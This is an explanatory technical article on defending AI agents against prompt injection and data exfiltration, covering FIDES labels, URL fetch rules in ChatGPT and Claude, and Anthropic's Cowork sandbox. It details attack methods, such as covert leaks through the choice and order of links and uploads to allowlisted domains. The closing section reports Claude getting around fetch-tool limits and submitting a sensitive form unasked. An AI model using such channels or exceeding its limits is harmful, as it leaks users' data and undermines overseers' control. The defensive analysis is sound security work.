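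The permitted readers policy doesn't stop prompt injection by itself. A stranger's email could still make Ana's assistant send something to Ben, but only something Ben may read anyway. The trusted action policy alone lets the agent send a secret to anyone, as long as no untrusted data influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues argue that we can assume such a release is intentional, but that assumption is generous, since they also point out that models misread their users.

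This matters because their tests used looser versions of both policies. For email and chat messages, a call had to satisfy only one policy. If Ana's assistant had read only trusted text, it could paste the takeover email into a message to Ben by mistake, and the check would allow it. The tests required both policies for only one tool, which adds people to a calendar event.

The tests also ignored the labels on arguments when they checked for trusted actions. A payment could go to an account number from an untrusted invoice, as long as the decision to pay was trusted. SPA would reject such a payment.

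### Results that the planner doesn't read

If an agent relies on labels alone, reading one untrusted email makes its whole conversation history untrusted, and it can't take any more trusted actions in that run.

FIDES avoids this by storing a tool's result in a *variable* when the result's label is stricter than the history's. The planner sees only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`, which it can use as an argument in a later call. Just before the policy check, the program replaces the name with the stored data and its original label.

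In one example from Costa et al., a user asks the agent to forward the top three emails to a colleague as a chat message. The planner calls the mail tool, gets a variable name instead of their text, and passes it to the messaging tool. The planner never reads the emails, so nothing in them can change whether it sends the message or who receives it. The emails keep their labels, so FIDES can still check whether the colleague may read them.

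FIDES hides only what it needs to from the planner. If a message's sender address and date are trusted but its text isn't, the planner sees the address and date, and gets a variable name in place of the text.

If the user wants a summary instead, the planner can have a second model write one. This isolated model has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable, which carries the labels of the emails the model read. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern. A malicious email can still spoil the summary, for instance with an instruction to leave it empty, but it can't make the planner send the summary to somebody else.

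For some tasks, the planner needs to read a variable's contents. Suppose Ana wants a calendar event created only if one of her emails contains a meeting request. The planner can *inspect* the emails, which copies them into its history, but the history then carries their label for the rest of the run.

### Answers that carry one bit

A safer option is to ask the isolated model for an answer in a fixed format. FIDES's design uses *constrained decoding*, which prevents a model from producing text outside that format. A yes-or-no answer then carries at most one bit of information.

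For the calendar task, the planner first has the isolated model check whether there is a meeting request, and inspects the yes-or-no answer. If it is yes, the isolated model puts the date and participants into a new variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool. The planner receives only one bit of information about Ana's mail, the yes or no.

FIDES records the data's format in the label. It ranks formats by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no answers at the bottom, choices from a fixed list above them and free text at the top. A policy can then let a yes or no from an untrusted email influence a consequential action while blocking free text from the same email. It can also make this kind of exception for confidential data.

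Short formats work well against prompt injection because, as *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) explains, a whole number or a yes-or-no answer can't contain a command. But a whole number of unlimited size can encode an entire email, so to protect a secret, the format must also limit the number's range.

Costa and colleagues set no limit on the number of such answers in one run, and the labels don't record how many there have been. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, just as joining two identical reader lists gives the same list. An assistant could ask 14 questions about the four-digit code in Ana's mailbox, one for each binary digit. Each answer would look like a single harmless bit, but if the company's policy released every yes-or-no answer, it would release the whole code.

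Later designs do count how much information each answer can carry. *Trident* (2026) describes a system that deducts log₂ of the number of possible values from a task's budget for each answer. Asking whether a message contains an invoice uses 1 bit, and asking which of three vendors sent it uses about 1.58 more, so the two questions use about 2.58 bits. The system also counts the length and order of a list unless the format fixes them. *L3M* (2026) uses the same logarithm for choices from a menu and notes that the bound holds only if the system meters every path.

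Fixed formats are untested in FIDES. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version they evaluated because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it, and Microsoft lists it as future work for its agent products.

### What explicit secrecy guarantees

Costa and colleagues show that their label-tracking loop can enforce a property called *explicit secrecy*. This property concerns the actions that a program performs in one run, treated as a fixed script without the decisions that led to them. According to *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019), the run satisfies explicit secrecy if and only if this script leaks nothing.

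Suppose the script is "read the takeover email and copy it into a message to Ben". A different email would produce a different message, so the script leaks. If the script is instead "read the takeover email, then send Ben the words 'Lunch at one?'", Ben gets the same message whatever the email contains, so this run passes. The assistant might have invited Carla if the takeover had been off, but the script no longer contains that decision.

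The formal version compares two possible states, d₁ and d₂, of the data that the tools can read and change. The notation d₁ =_L d₂ means that the states agree on everything the observer may see, though their secrets may differ. The planner starts with an internal state σ and a latest message m, and g stands for the combined effect of the tool calls in a complete or partial run. The pair (σ, m) satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every d₁ and every run from (σ, m, d₁) with effect g,

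g(d₁) =_L g(d₂) for every d₂ with d₁ =_L d₂.

Both sides use the same g. Noninterference would instead compare the two outcomes when the agent chooses its calls afresh in the second state.

Taken literally, this formula seems weaker than the explanation in words. It treats the conversation history as part of the script, so a secret that the model has copied from an earlier result into an argument stays the same on both sides. FIDES's label rules do cover such copying, because the model's response inherits the labels of everything the model has read.

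A gate can enforce explicit secrecy because it concerns one run at a time. Costa and colleagues describe their version as similar to an older condition by Dennis Volpano. *Liberalizing Dependency* (2010) classifies Volpano's condition as a safety property, the only type of rule that Fred Schneider's monitors can enforce.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- **The labels are correct.** In their tests, Costa and colleagues took an email's readers to be its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely.
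- **The user, the model and the tools are trustworthy.** Costa and colleagues include the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions, and Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, add the code of the tools. FIDES also treats the user's request as public by default, so it wouldn't protect a secret that Ana typed into the request herself.
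- **The observer can't see the model's inputs and outputs.** The observer may see the effects of some tool calls and may tamper with untrusted sources.
- **The model is deterministic.** The proof assumes that the same input always produces the same response. It therefore applies directly to most deployed models only with their random choices fixed in advance.

Correct labels may be the hardest of these to ensure. Microsoft has released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), says that the output of a tool without labels is trusted and public by default. Microsoft's documentation gives the default as untrusted and public, and says that a forgotten tool therefore "fails closed". That is true for integrity but not for secrecy, because if Ana's company forgot to label the mailbox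 tool, the confidentiality check would treat the takeover email as public under either default.

### A leak through the order of calls

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may learn "limited information leaked through the decisions made by the agent". The lunch invitations show how this could happen, though not in the simplest case, where the assistant reads the takeover email and then writes "Lunch at one?" itself. That text inherits the label {Ana}, so the permitted readers policy blocks the assistant from sending it to Ben or Carla.

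Suppose, however, that the company keeps a standard invitation in a shared file that Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev may all read. The assistant loads the invitation into a variable and then inspects the takeover email. It sends the invitation to Ben first and Carla second if the takeover is on, but to Carla first if it is off.

Each message passes the permitted readers policy because Ben and Carla may both read the invitation. The calls also pass the trusted action policy because the board's email is trusted. Yet an administrator who knows the code can read the takeover decision from the order of messages in the log. FIDES doesn't prevent this because it tracks where the text came from, but not why it went to Ben first. With all three colleagues on the list, there are 3! = 6 possible orders, so the order can carry log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits.

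The assistant could also signal by waiting a few minutes before it sends the invitation, and someone watching the network might learn something from the length of the data packets. Costa and colleagues' model doesn't include timing or packet length, so their proof doesn't cover these channels.

### Why FIDES stops there

Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference as too restrictive. They argue that in practice it would amount to the strict rule against sending anything after reading secret data. The table compares that rule with FIDES's permitted readers policy on some of Ana's requests.

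| Ana's request | No sending after reading the mailbox | Permitted readers policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tell Ben that the meeting is at three | Allow | Allow |
| Find the meeting time in Ben's last email and confirm it to him | Block | Allow |
| Reply to everyone who wrote about the budget | Block | Allow each reply that uses only text its recipient may read |
| Search the web for the rival named in the takeover email | Block | Block |
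| Send Ben a summary of the takeover email | Block | Block |

The argument holds up well in this case. The strict rule blocks the second and third requests, which FIDES can handle because it labels each email separately. (This assumes that the planner leaves the emails in variables. If it inspected the whole mailbox, its own words would get the label {Ana}, and it would be nearly as restricted as under the strict rule.)

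*Liberalizing Dependency* observes that ordinary checks, such as access control and error handling, routinely create implicit flows, which may explain why many security tools ignore such flows by design. A tool that reported all of them would presumably raise many false alarms. Explicit flows are also more attractive to attackers, because the same attack can copy any secret.

However, SPA, by Girrens and Wang, catches some implicit flows and still allows messages after a read if they don't depend on the secret. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, its label checks reduced the success rate from 53.0% to 29.0%. The loss again came mainly from integrity checks, so it isn't clear how much tracking implicit flows lowers the rate by itself.

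### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues also used AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. They paired every task with every attacker goal in the same setting. They assumed that the attacker knew which tools the agent had and could hide instructions in the data the agent read.

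Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With suitable policies, none succeeded against either system. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers reviewed them and concluded none was a real injection. The scoring counts some attacks as successful when the agent requests a forbidden call, even if the policy blocks it.

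The basic planner with policies was just as secure, so the main benefit of FIDES's variables is that the agent completes more tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each planner completed with policies on and no attack.

| Setting | Basic, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Basic, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 37.0% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 73.0% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
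| Banking | 37.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 20.0% | 47.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Average of the four | 41.9% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

Costa and colleagues report these gains as 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. FIDES did worse than the basic planner on travel, where the policies allow many tools even after the agent has read untrusted text. The basic planner therefore lost little performance, while FIDES still had to use variables, which GPT-4o often mixed up.

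Security also still reduced the number of tasks completed. With o1, the basic planner without policies completed 84% of tasks on average, about 23 points more than FIDES with policies. Some of this loss was intended. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trusted action policy is designed to prevent.

Hiding data can also lead to odd decisions. In one task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It could see the amounts and dates, but the descriptions were hidden in variables. Without ever looking at them, it judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. The run still counted as a success and broke no policy.

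In the test that produced the perfect security score, the researchers labeled a type of field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This is a reasonable way to test whether enforcement works, but a company has no list of future attacks. The experiment also didn't look for coded leaks. Its attackers tried to make the agent take forbidden actions, and the tested version put only untrusted data into variables, not data that was merely confidential.

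### Planning around the policies

FIDES doesn't give its planner the policies it has to satisfy, so the planner may inspect an untrusted variable too early and lose the ability to finish its task. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues, a group that includes most of the FIDES team, presented a version called Prudentia, which gives the model the policy for each tool and has it write a plan before it inspects a variable.

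Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of untrusted data, which means vouching for it so that the agent can read it and still take trusted actions. For example, if an untrusted email lists ten tasks that each require a consequential call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to systems like FIDES. Those comparisons measured a protected agent that got no human help against an unprotected one that, in a real product, would ask for permission before every consequential action. The researchers therefore counted how many tasks each agent completed without help, and how many approvals and endorsements it needed over all the tasks it completed.

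| Model | Completed without help: FIDES | Completed without help: Prudentia | Requests to the user: FIDES | Requests to the user: Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

These figures come from AgentDojo, with the original study's policies. The gain was largest with GPT-5, the strongest model in the test. A basic GPT-5 agent, which had to ask before every consequential call, completed only 35.1% of tasks without help. GPT-4o, the only model in the table without built-in reasoning, did worse with Prudentia on both measures, so the method seems to depend on a model that can plan. All four models are now old, and current ones may well benefit more.

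Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses copies of the websites GitLab and Reddit. Hidden instructions diverted the basic agent in 15–61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and an agent can do either without reading any untrusted text.

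With GPT-4o, the extra planning raised the average cost of a banking task from about 1.5 cents with FIDES to 3.9 cents with Prudentia, though the researchers had not tried to reduce that cost.

Prudentia doesn't change how FIDES enforces its policies, so the guarantee still covers only explicit flows. Endorsement may also make accidental leaks easier. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar button for marking secret data as less secret, because whether that is appropriate depends too much on the situation. But their policies let a message go to someone outside the list of readers if the decision to send it is trusted. If Ana endorsed a supplier's email so that her assistant could act on it, the assistant would stay in a trusted state and could then send Ben the takeover email by mistake, without asking her again.

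## Rules on which web addresses an agent may open: ChatGPT and Claude

FIDES works only if every piece of data has a correct label. For web browsing in ChatGPT and Claude, OpenAI and Anthropic adopted simpler rules, which check the address of each page but not how sensitive the agent's data is. Such a rule can stop an agent from writing a secret into an address, but the agent can still reveal something through its choice among permitted addresses. In July 2026, the security researcher Ayush Paul showed that these choices could spell out private details about a Claude user.

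### What a page request sends

To open a web page, a browser sends the page's address to the server. Addresses often contain more than a location. A railway site, for example, may put the stations and date of a timetable search into the address of the results page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses they receive, so whoever runs a site can read them later. Software also requests addresses in the background to load images or preview links, which the user may never notice.

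Suppose Ana's assistant can open web pages as well as read her mail. A stranger's page might contain hidden instructions to open an address on the stranger's site with the takeover decision added to it. If the assistant follows them, the decision ends up in the server's log through an explicit flow, even if the server returns an empty page.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can steal data from any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A tool that opens web pages supplies the last two by itself, because it reads text written by strangers and sends web addresses to outside servers.

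One request can carry a lot of data. Claude's tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Web fetch tool*. If a model could freely choose 200 of those characters from a set of 64 letters, digits and symbols, the address could carry 200 × log₂ 64 = 1,200 bits, enough for four 256-bit encryption keys.

### OpenAI's public-address rule

OpenAI gives two reasons why it isn't enough to let the agent open only well-known sites. First, many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a request that passes a check on the first site can still end up at an attacker's server. Second, people visit far more sites than any list of well-known ones covers. A strict list would produce frequent warnings, and users would learn to click through them without thinking.

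An earlier version of ChatGPT's address check accepted every address on one well-known search engine's domain, and researchers at the security company Tenable used this to get around the check.

In January 2026, OpenAI described a newer check, which depends on whether an address is already public. The company runs a crawler, which visits public web pages and records their addresses without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. Before an agent can open a page automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. If the address is there, the agent can load the page. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and waits for a decision.

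OpenAI reasons that an address is much less likely to contain the user's private data if it was public before the conversation and independently of it. A stranger's web address with Ana's takeover decision added to the end would almost certainly not be in the index.

OpenAI wants to protect against an attacker who puts instructions into web content and reads the requests that arrive at a server. The company claims to guarantee only that the agent won't quietly leak user-specific data "through the URL itself" (the web address). It doesn't promise that pages are truthful or free of harmful instructions. The guarantee is also limited to quiet leaks, so a user who dismisses the warning can still send the data.

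The rule creates extra work when a harmless address isn't publicly known. If an airline emails Ana a check-in link containing her booking code, no crawler should have seen it. The same is true of a page published a minute ago, and often of search results on a railway site. In these cases the agent has to find another source or interrupt her. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how often this happens, so it is hard to tell how well the rule avoids the excessive warnings OpenAI expected from a list of trusted sites.

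A rule of this kind also has to cover every part of the product that can request an address. OpenAI added its first address check in December 2023 but left it out of some places, including the Mac and iPhone apps, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. The security researcher who wrote the post, and who reported such leaks to OpenAI in early 2023, considers the new rule a significant improvement but worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about it and may build features that skip it.

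There is some evidence that ChatGPT resists these attacks. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested hidden instructions meant to make an agent send out a secret. It found no leaks in 48 valid trials on ChatGPT itself, but the model leaked in up to 100% of trials when the researchers used it through OpenAI's programming interface. The researchers couldn't see inside the product, so the paper doesn't attribute the difference to any particular safeguard. Zero leaks in 48 trials is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

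In the same study, the effect of a confidentiality policy in the model's instructions depended on its wording. The policy reduced leaks from 31.9% to 0% when it forbade disclosure "in any form", but the leak rate was 48.8% when it listed specific behaviors without that phrase. A rule outside the model, such as a check against an index, is attractive because it doesn't depend on wording in this way.

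### Claude's fetch rule

Anthropic's rule depends on where in the conversation an address came from. When the company released its web fetch tool for developers in September 2025, it barred Claude from opening addresses that Claude had composed itself. An address had to have already appeared in a user's message or in the results of certain tools, including web search.

This completely blocks the simplest attack. An attacker might persuade Claude to write an address containing Ana's secret, but the tool would not open it, because the address had appeared nowhere else.

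Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, thought this restriction gave the most protection against common attacks, but he noticed a weakness in how the rule identifies the user's text. Many applications paste outside text, such as an email, into the "user message" that they send to the model. If Ana's company built her assistant this way, the tool would treat an address in a stranger's email as if Ana had typed it.

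Willison found that Claude's consumer app had the same limit. He concluded that nobody could use its fetch tool to send data out, because Claude couldn't open an address it had constructed. This doesn't follow, since a model that can't write its own addresses may still be able to choose among addresses someone else wrote.

### The disclosure of July 2026

In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) asked whether a website could obtain what Claude remembered about a user. The Claude app writes a daily summary of the user's recent conversations and adds it to every new conversation. It can also search older ones. Paul considered this memory system secure by itself but suspected it would be less safe when combined with web browsing.

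Paul first asked Claude to put his name into an address on his own site, and the fetch rule blocked the request. But besides addresses from the user's message and search results, the rule allowed Claude to open links on pages it had already fetched. A site's owner could therefore give Claude a set of links to choose from and learn something from the one it opened. Through a series of such choices, Paul's site received his name, his employer and his home city, which is a common answer to a security question. Nothing in Claude's conversation with him showed this.

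Once Claude accepted Paul's pretext, the gate allowed every request because each one followed the rule. Claude never wrote an address, and no single address contained anything that Claude had composed from memory. Claude's own caution offered some protection, since Paul's simpler attempts failed and he needed a more believable pretext.

*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already found the problem internally, so it did not pay Paul a reward. Anthropic then removed the tool's ability to open links found in pages it had fetched. *« Les gens leur confient tout »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) also reports that Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

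The table compares the rules. It assumes that ChatGPT accepts an address the user has typed, which is how Embrace The Red understands its behavior.

| Address | ChatGPT | Claude app before the fix | Claude app after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed by the user | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Returned by web search | Allow if the crawler has seen it | Allow | Allow |
| Found only as a link on a fetched page | Allow if the crawler has seen it | Allow | Refuse |
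| Composed by the model from private data | Find another site or warn the user | Refuse | Refuse |

### Counting the choices

The leak in Claude was an implicit flow, like the choice between inviting Ben and inviting Carla. Suppose a site offers an agent 26 permitted addresses and the agent opens one. The site's owner can distinguish 26 outcomes, so the choice carries at most

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

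If the agent makes eight such choices, there are 26⁸ possible sequences, or about 209 billion, and the limit is 8 × log₂ 26 ≈ 37.6 bits. Identifying one of the world's 8 billion people takes about 33 bits.

These figures assume that the agent always opens exactly eight pages. If it can stop sooner, the number of pages it opens can also carry information, but this raises the limit only to about 37.7 bits. The owner can also see when each request arrives, so an agent that deliberately varied the timing could send more.

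The address rules still greatly reduce how much an agent can send in one fetch. Without them, a single address could carry 1,200 bits. An agent that can only choose among 26 addresses would need 256 fetches to send that much, and someone might notice it opening hundreds of pages. But Ana's takeover needs only one choice between two addresses.

OpenAI's rule has the same limitation. Its principle concerns what an address contains, but the agent's decision to open a public address that contains nothing about Ana can still depend on her mail. A choice among 1,000 indexed pages on one site can convey up to 10 bits. A choice among 10,000 pages can convey up to 13.3 bits, so a single fetch could reveal which of the 10,000 possible four-digit codes is in her mailbox.

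OpenAI's accompanying paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges this risk, according to Embrace The Red. The index makes the attack harder than it was in Claude, because a site can't invent new addresses during the conversation and can use only those the crawler has already recorded. But many ordinary websites already have enough indexed pages, and each doubling of their number lets each fetch leak one more bit.

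A site's owner normally sees only requests to that site. If the 26 addresses belong to 26 unrelated owners, each owner learns only whether the agent opened their page, which is at most 1 bit per choice. But a rule about which pages the agent may open doesn't limit what it writes in its search queries.

### Lowering the limit

A company can allow fewer addresses, allow fewer fetches or hide the choices from the site's owner. The table shows how much each measure helps, starting from the example of eight choices.

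| What the site's owner can see | Possible outcomes | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Eight choices among 26 addresses | 209 billion | 37.6 bits |
| Eight choices among 13 addresses | 816 million | 29.6 bits |
| Eight choices among 2 addresses | 256 | 8 bits |
| Two choices among 26 addresses | 676 | 9.4 bits |
| Eight choices among the same 26 addresses, with no repeats | 63 billion | 35.9 bits |
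| The same, with the order hidden | 1.56 million | 20.6 bits |
| The same requests whatever the secret is | 1 | 0 bits |

Halving the number of addresses an agent can choose from removes only 1 bit of information per choice, so a company has to cut the number drastically to make much difference. Anthropic's fix does this by preventing Claude from following links on fetched pages, but following links is a large part of browsing. If Ana asks Claude to read a report whose chapters are on separate pages, Claude can open the table of contents but not the chapters linked from it, unless a search also returns them or she pastes in their addresses.

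Developers can also restrict Claude's tool to a list of domains. Willison calls this a much stronger protection, but warns that it is hard to find domains that nobody can use to get data out.

**Allowing fewer fetches** lowers the limit proportionally, so two fetches carry a quarter as much as eight. Developers can set a maximum for Claude's tool, but there is none by default. In the newer version of Anthropic's documentation, *Web fetch 工具*, the maximum applies to a single turn, which is roughly everything Claude does in reply to one message. An agent limited to two fetches per turn could still make eight over four turns. A low maximum also rules out some useful tasks, since an agent that may open only two pages can look up a fact but can't compare twenty hotels.

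**No repeated visits.** Embrace The Red suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in a session, or storing each page for a few minutes so that a second request never reaches the site. This would disrupt a simple code in which each address stands for one letter, because most words repeat letters. But a code designed around the restriction would lose very little capacity. With 26 fixed addresses, eight visits to different addresses can still carry 35.9 bits. If the agent chooses from a new set of addresses each time, the restriction doesn't lower the maximum.

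Losing the order of the requests matters more. Embrace The Red notes that requests sometimes arrive out of order, and if the owner could tell only which eight pages the agent had opened, the limit would fall to 20.6 bits. An agent can keep its requests in order by waiting for each page before it requests the next, so a company would have to shuffle them deliberately. It could do so only when the agent knows in advance which pages it needs.

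Claude's fetch tool stores pages and reuses the stored copies by default, mainly to save time. If no copy exists, the request still reaches the site, and Anthropic warns that publishers may keep the addresses they receive. To hide completely which pages it chooses, the agent would have to read only copies that a crawler saved before the conversation began. The site's owner would then see the crawler's visits, which don't depend on Ana's secrets. But the agent would lose access to live prices, pages behind a login and anything published since the crawler's last visit.

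The software could instead open all 26 links every time and give the model only the page it selected. This resembles the unnecessary disk accesses in Lampson's enforcement rule. The owner would see the same 26 requests whichever page the agent chose, but each step would take 26 times as many requests. Preparing two steps in advance would take 26 + 26² = 702 requests. The decision to open the links would also have to be independent of the secret, since the owner could learn something from whether they were opened.

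OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that Willison (2026) describes, limits outgoing network requests. A company could also apply Fred Schneider's rule against sending after reading by forbidding web requests once the agent has private data. But in Claude's app, the memory summary is present from the first message, so that rule would forbid browsing from the start, and users would have to choose between memory and browsing.

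### After the fix

Anthropic has closed the path that Paul used in the consumer app, but according to the November 2026 documentation, its tool for developers by default still accepts links from fetched pages. Developers can turn off this source with the `url_sources` setting and keep the addresses returned by search. Those who have read only about the fix to the app might not realize that they need to do this.

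By default, the developer tool can let through an address that Claude wrote. It accepts addresses from the results of the developer's own tools, and some of those results repeat what Claude sent. For example, if Claude puts an address in a command and an error message quotes the command, the address counts as permitted because it appears in a tool result. Anthropic's documentation explains this and shows how to exclude such tools. The problem is again an explicit flow, because the address can contain the secret itself.

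Anthropic has added a check for this kind of copying. The tool refuses addresses that appear to contain a password or access key, unless the credential appears in the developer's instructions or the user's message. The check should stop some careless or malicious copying, but it examines one address at a time, so it wouldn't detect a password spread over several choices of address. It also wouldn't catch the takeover decision, which doesn't look like a credential.

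In the repaired app, Claude still decides which search results to open. Suppose a search returns two pages from the same site and Claude may open at most one. The site's owner can distinguish three outcomes (the first page, the second or neither), so Claude's decision can carry up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. The fix stops the owner from adding new links after Claude arrives, but the takeover needs less than 1.6 bits.

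## Allowed domains and removed connections: Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports of 2026

The fetch rules in ChatGPT and Claude check the full address of each page. A coarser and very common rule is a list of domains that an agent's software may contact, with no check on the rest of the request. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described how private files could leave one of the company's products through a domain on such a list. By the end of the year, Anthropic had cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, and OpenAI had done the same for frontier training. No attacker was directing the models in the incidents that led to these decisions.

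### The design of Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is an agent for office work that runs on the user's computer. Most of its users can't tell whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic chose limits that always apply instead of asking users for approval.

Cowork runs commands in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating-system kernel and files. It *mounts* a folder the user selects and a folder of Claude's settings, which makes both visible inside the virtual machine. The user's other files and the passwords and keys in the computer's keychain are not visible there. Cowork also has an allowlist of domains and a proxy, a program that relays network requests to those domains and drops all others.

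The folder limit strongly protects files outside the folder. If Ana keeps a memo about the takeover elsewhere on her computer, no command in the virtual machine can copy it. Claude also can't encode the secret in lunch invitations, because it never learns it. But this protection lasts only while Claude has no other source. If Ana connects her mailbox to Cowork, Claude can read the takeover email without accessing the folder.

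Anthropic loosened its original design, which ran the whole agent loop inside the virtual machine, because Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. It moved the loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved out the local tool servers, which are programs that give Claude extra tools, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the user's computer. Lampson's transitivity rule would require a company to trust these servers, since the virtual machine no longer confines them.

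Isolation also prevents a company's security software from monitoring what Claude does inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

### A leak to an approved domain

Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their domain was on the allowlist. Customers can also use that domain to upload files to their own Anthropic accounts. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files from the folder to an attacker's account. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the allowlist.

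The proxy's rule depended only on the domain. Uploads to Ana's account and to a stranger's account go to the same domain, so a gate that checks only the domain must allow both or refuse both. The table shows how the original rule and Anthropic's repair treat some requests from a folder that contains the takeover memo.

| Request | Domain | Account | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
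| Send the memo to Claude for a summary | Anthropic's | Ana's session | Allow | Allow |
| Upload the memo | Anthropic's | A stranger's | Allow | Refuse |
| Upload the memo | A stranger's | Any | Refuse | Refuse |

The rule controlled which company's computers received the data, but Ana cares about which people can read it. The leak was an explicit flow and needed no code. A one-megabyte document contains 8 million bits, over 200,000 times as many as the eight choices among 26 web addresses could carry.

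Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding another proxy, which intercepts requests to Anthropic's domain and passes only those that carry the credential issued to that session, so it blocks requests with the attacker's credential. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something themselves, presumably because a server could then contact a site that Cowork is not allowed to reach.

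This check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request with a stranger's credential from a request sent by the stranger's own software. The proxy therefore sits inside the virtual machine, where the credential's origin is known. It is also more exposed there. Anthropic expects only two of the machine's six main isolation mechanisms to survive if Claude gains full control of the system inside it.

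Unlike most of the measures discussed so far, the repair inconveniences users very little. Cowork's ordinary requests already carry the right credential, and the gate can check each request without a record of earlier ones. The repair does prevent work with a second Anthropic account, so a developer couldn't use Cowork to test a program that contacts Anthropic with the developer's own key.

Anthropic concludes that an allowed domain is a "capability grant", because it lets the agent use every function of that domain. Suppose Ana's company adds a file-sharing service to the list so that Cowork can download suppliers' price lists. Unless something else prevents it, Cowork can also upload files to any account on that service. Anthropic could close the gap on its own domain because it issues the credentials and knows which session each belongs to. Ana's company would have to build a similar check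 for another company's service and update it as the service changed.

### Approvals and the February exercise

The other obvious way to stop such an upload is to ask the user first. Claude Code originally let Claude read files freely but asked for permission before it could write, run commands or use the network. Users approved roughly 93% of these requests.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic gives no figure for the share of harmful requests that users approved, which would be more informative. Experienced users approved automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupted Claude more often while it worked. Supervising this way is reasonable for a long programming task but much less useful against a leak, which may be over before anyone interrupts.

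Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets Claude write only inside the project folder and turns off the network by default. Permission requests fell by 84% because Claude no longer had to ask about actions that could do little damage.

In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked like an ordinary task but included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate for those instructions could be as low as about 80%, and the exercise didn't measure how often Claude would follow other instructions of this kind.

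Anthropic explains that its model-level defenses rely on what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions. It concludes that only network and file limits would have worked. The exercise didn't test those limits, but the argument is convincing for files, because if Claude can't read the credentials, no wording can make it send them.

The argument for network limits is weaker than the argument for file limits. As Anthropic's Cowork case shows, a network limit stops the upload only if no permitted service can carry the data to the same person. The file limit doesn't depend on how well someone chose the allowed domains.

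Defenses inside the model can still be quite good. In a prompt injection test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has since replaced, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt. The figure rose to 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures. In Anthropic's "auto mode", a second model approves or blocks commands. It blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses around 17% of actions that go beyond what the user asked for. Repeated attempts don't change what a fixed rule allows, as long as the code that enforces it works.

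### Incidents without an attacker

Anthropic warned in May that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions "nobody thought to write down". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, reports that Claude sometimes used ordinary web services to get around limits in its fetch tool. It also describes other unintended actions, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

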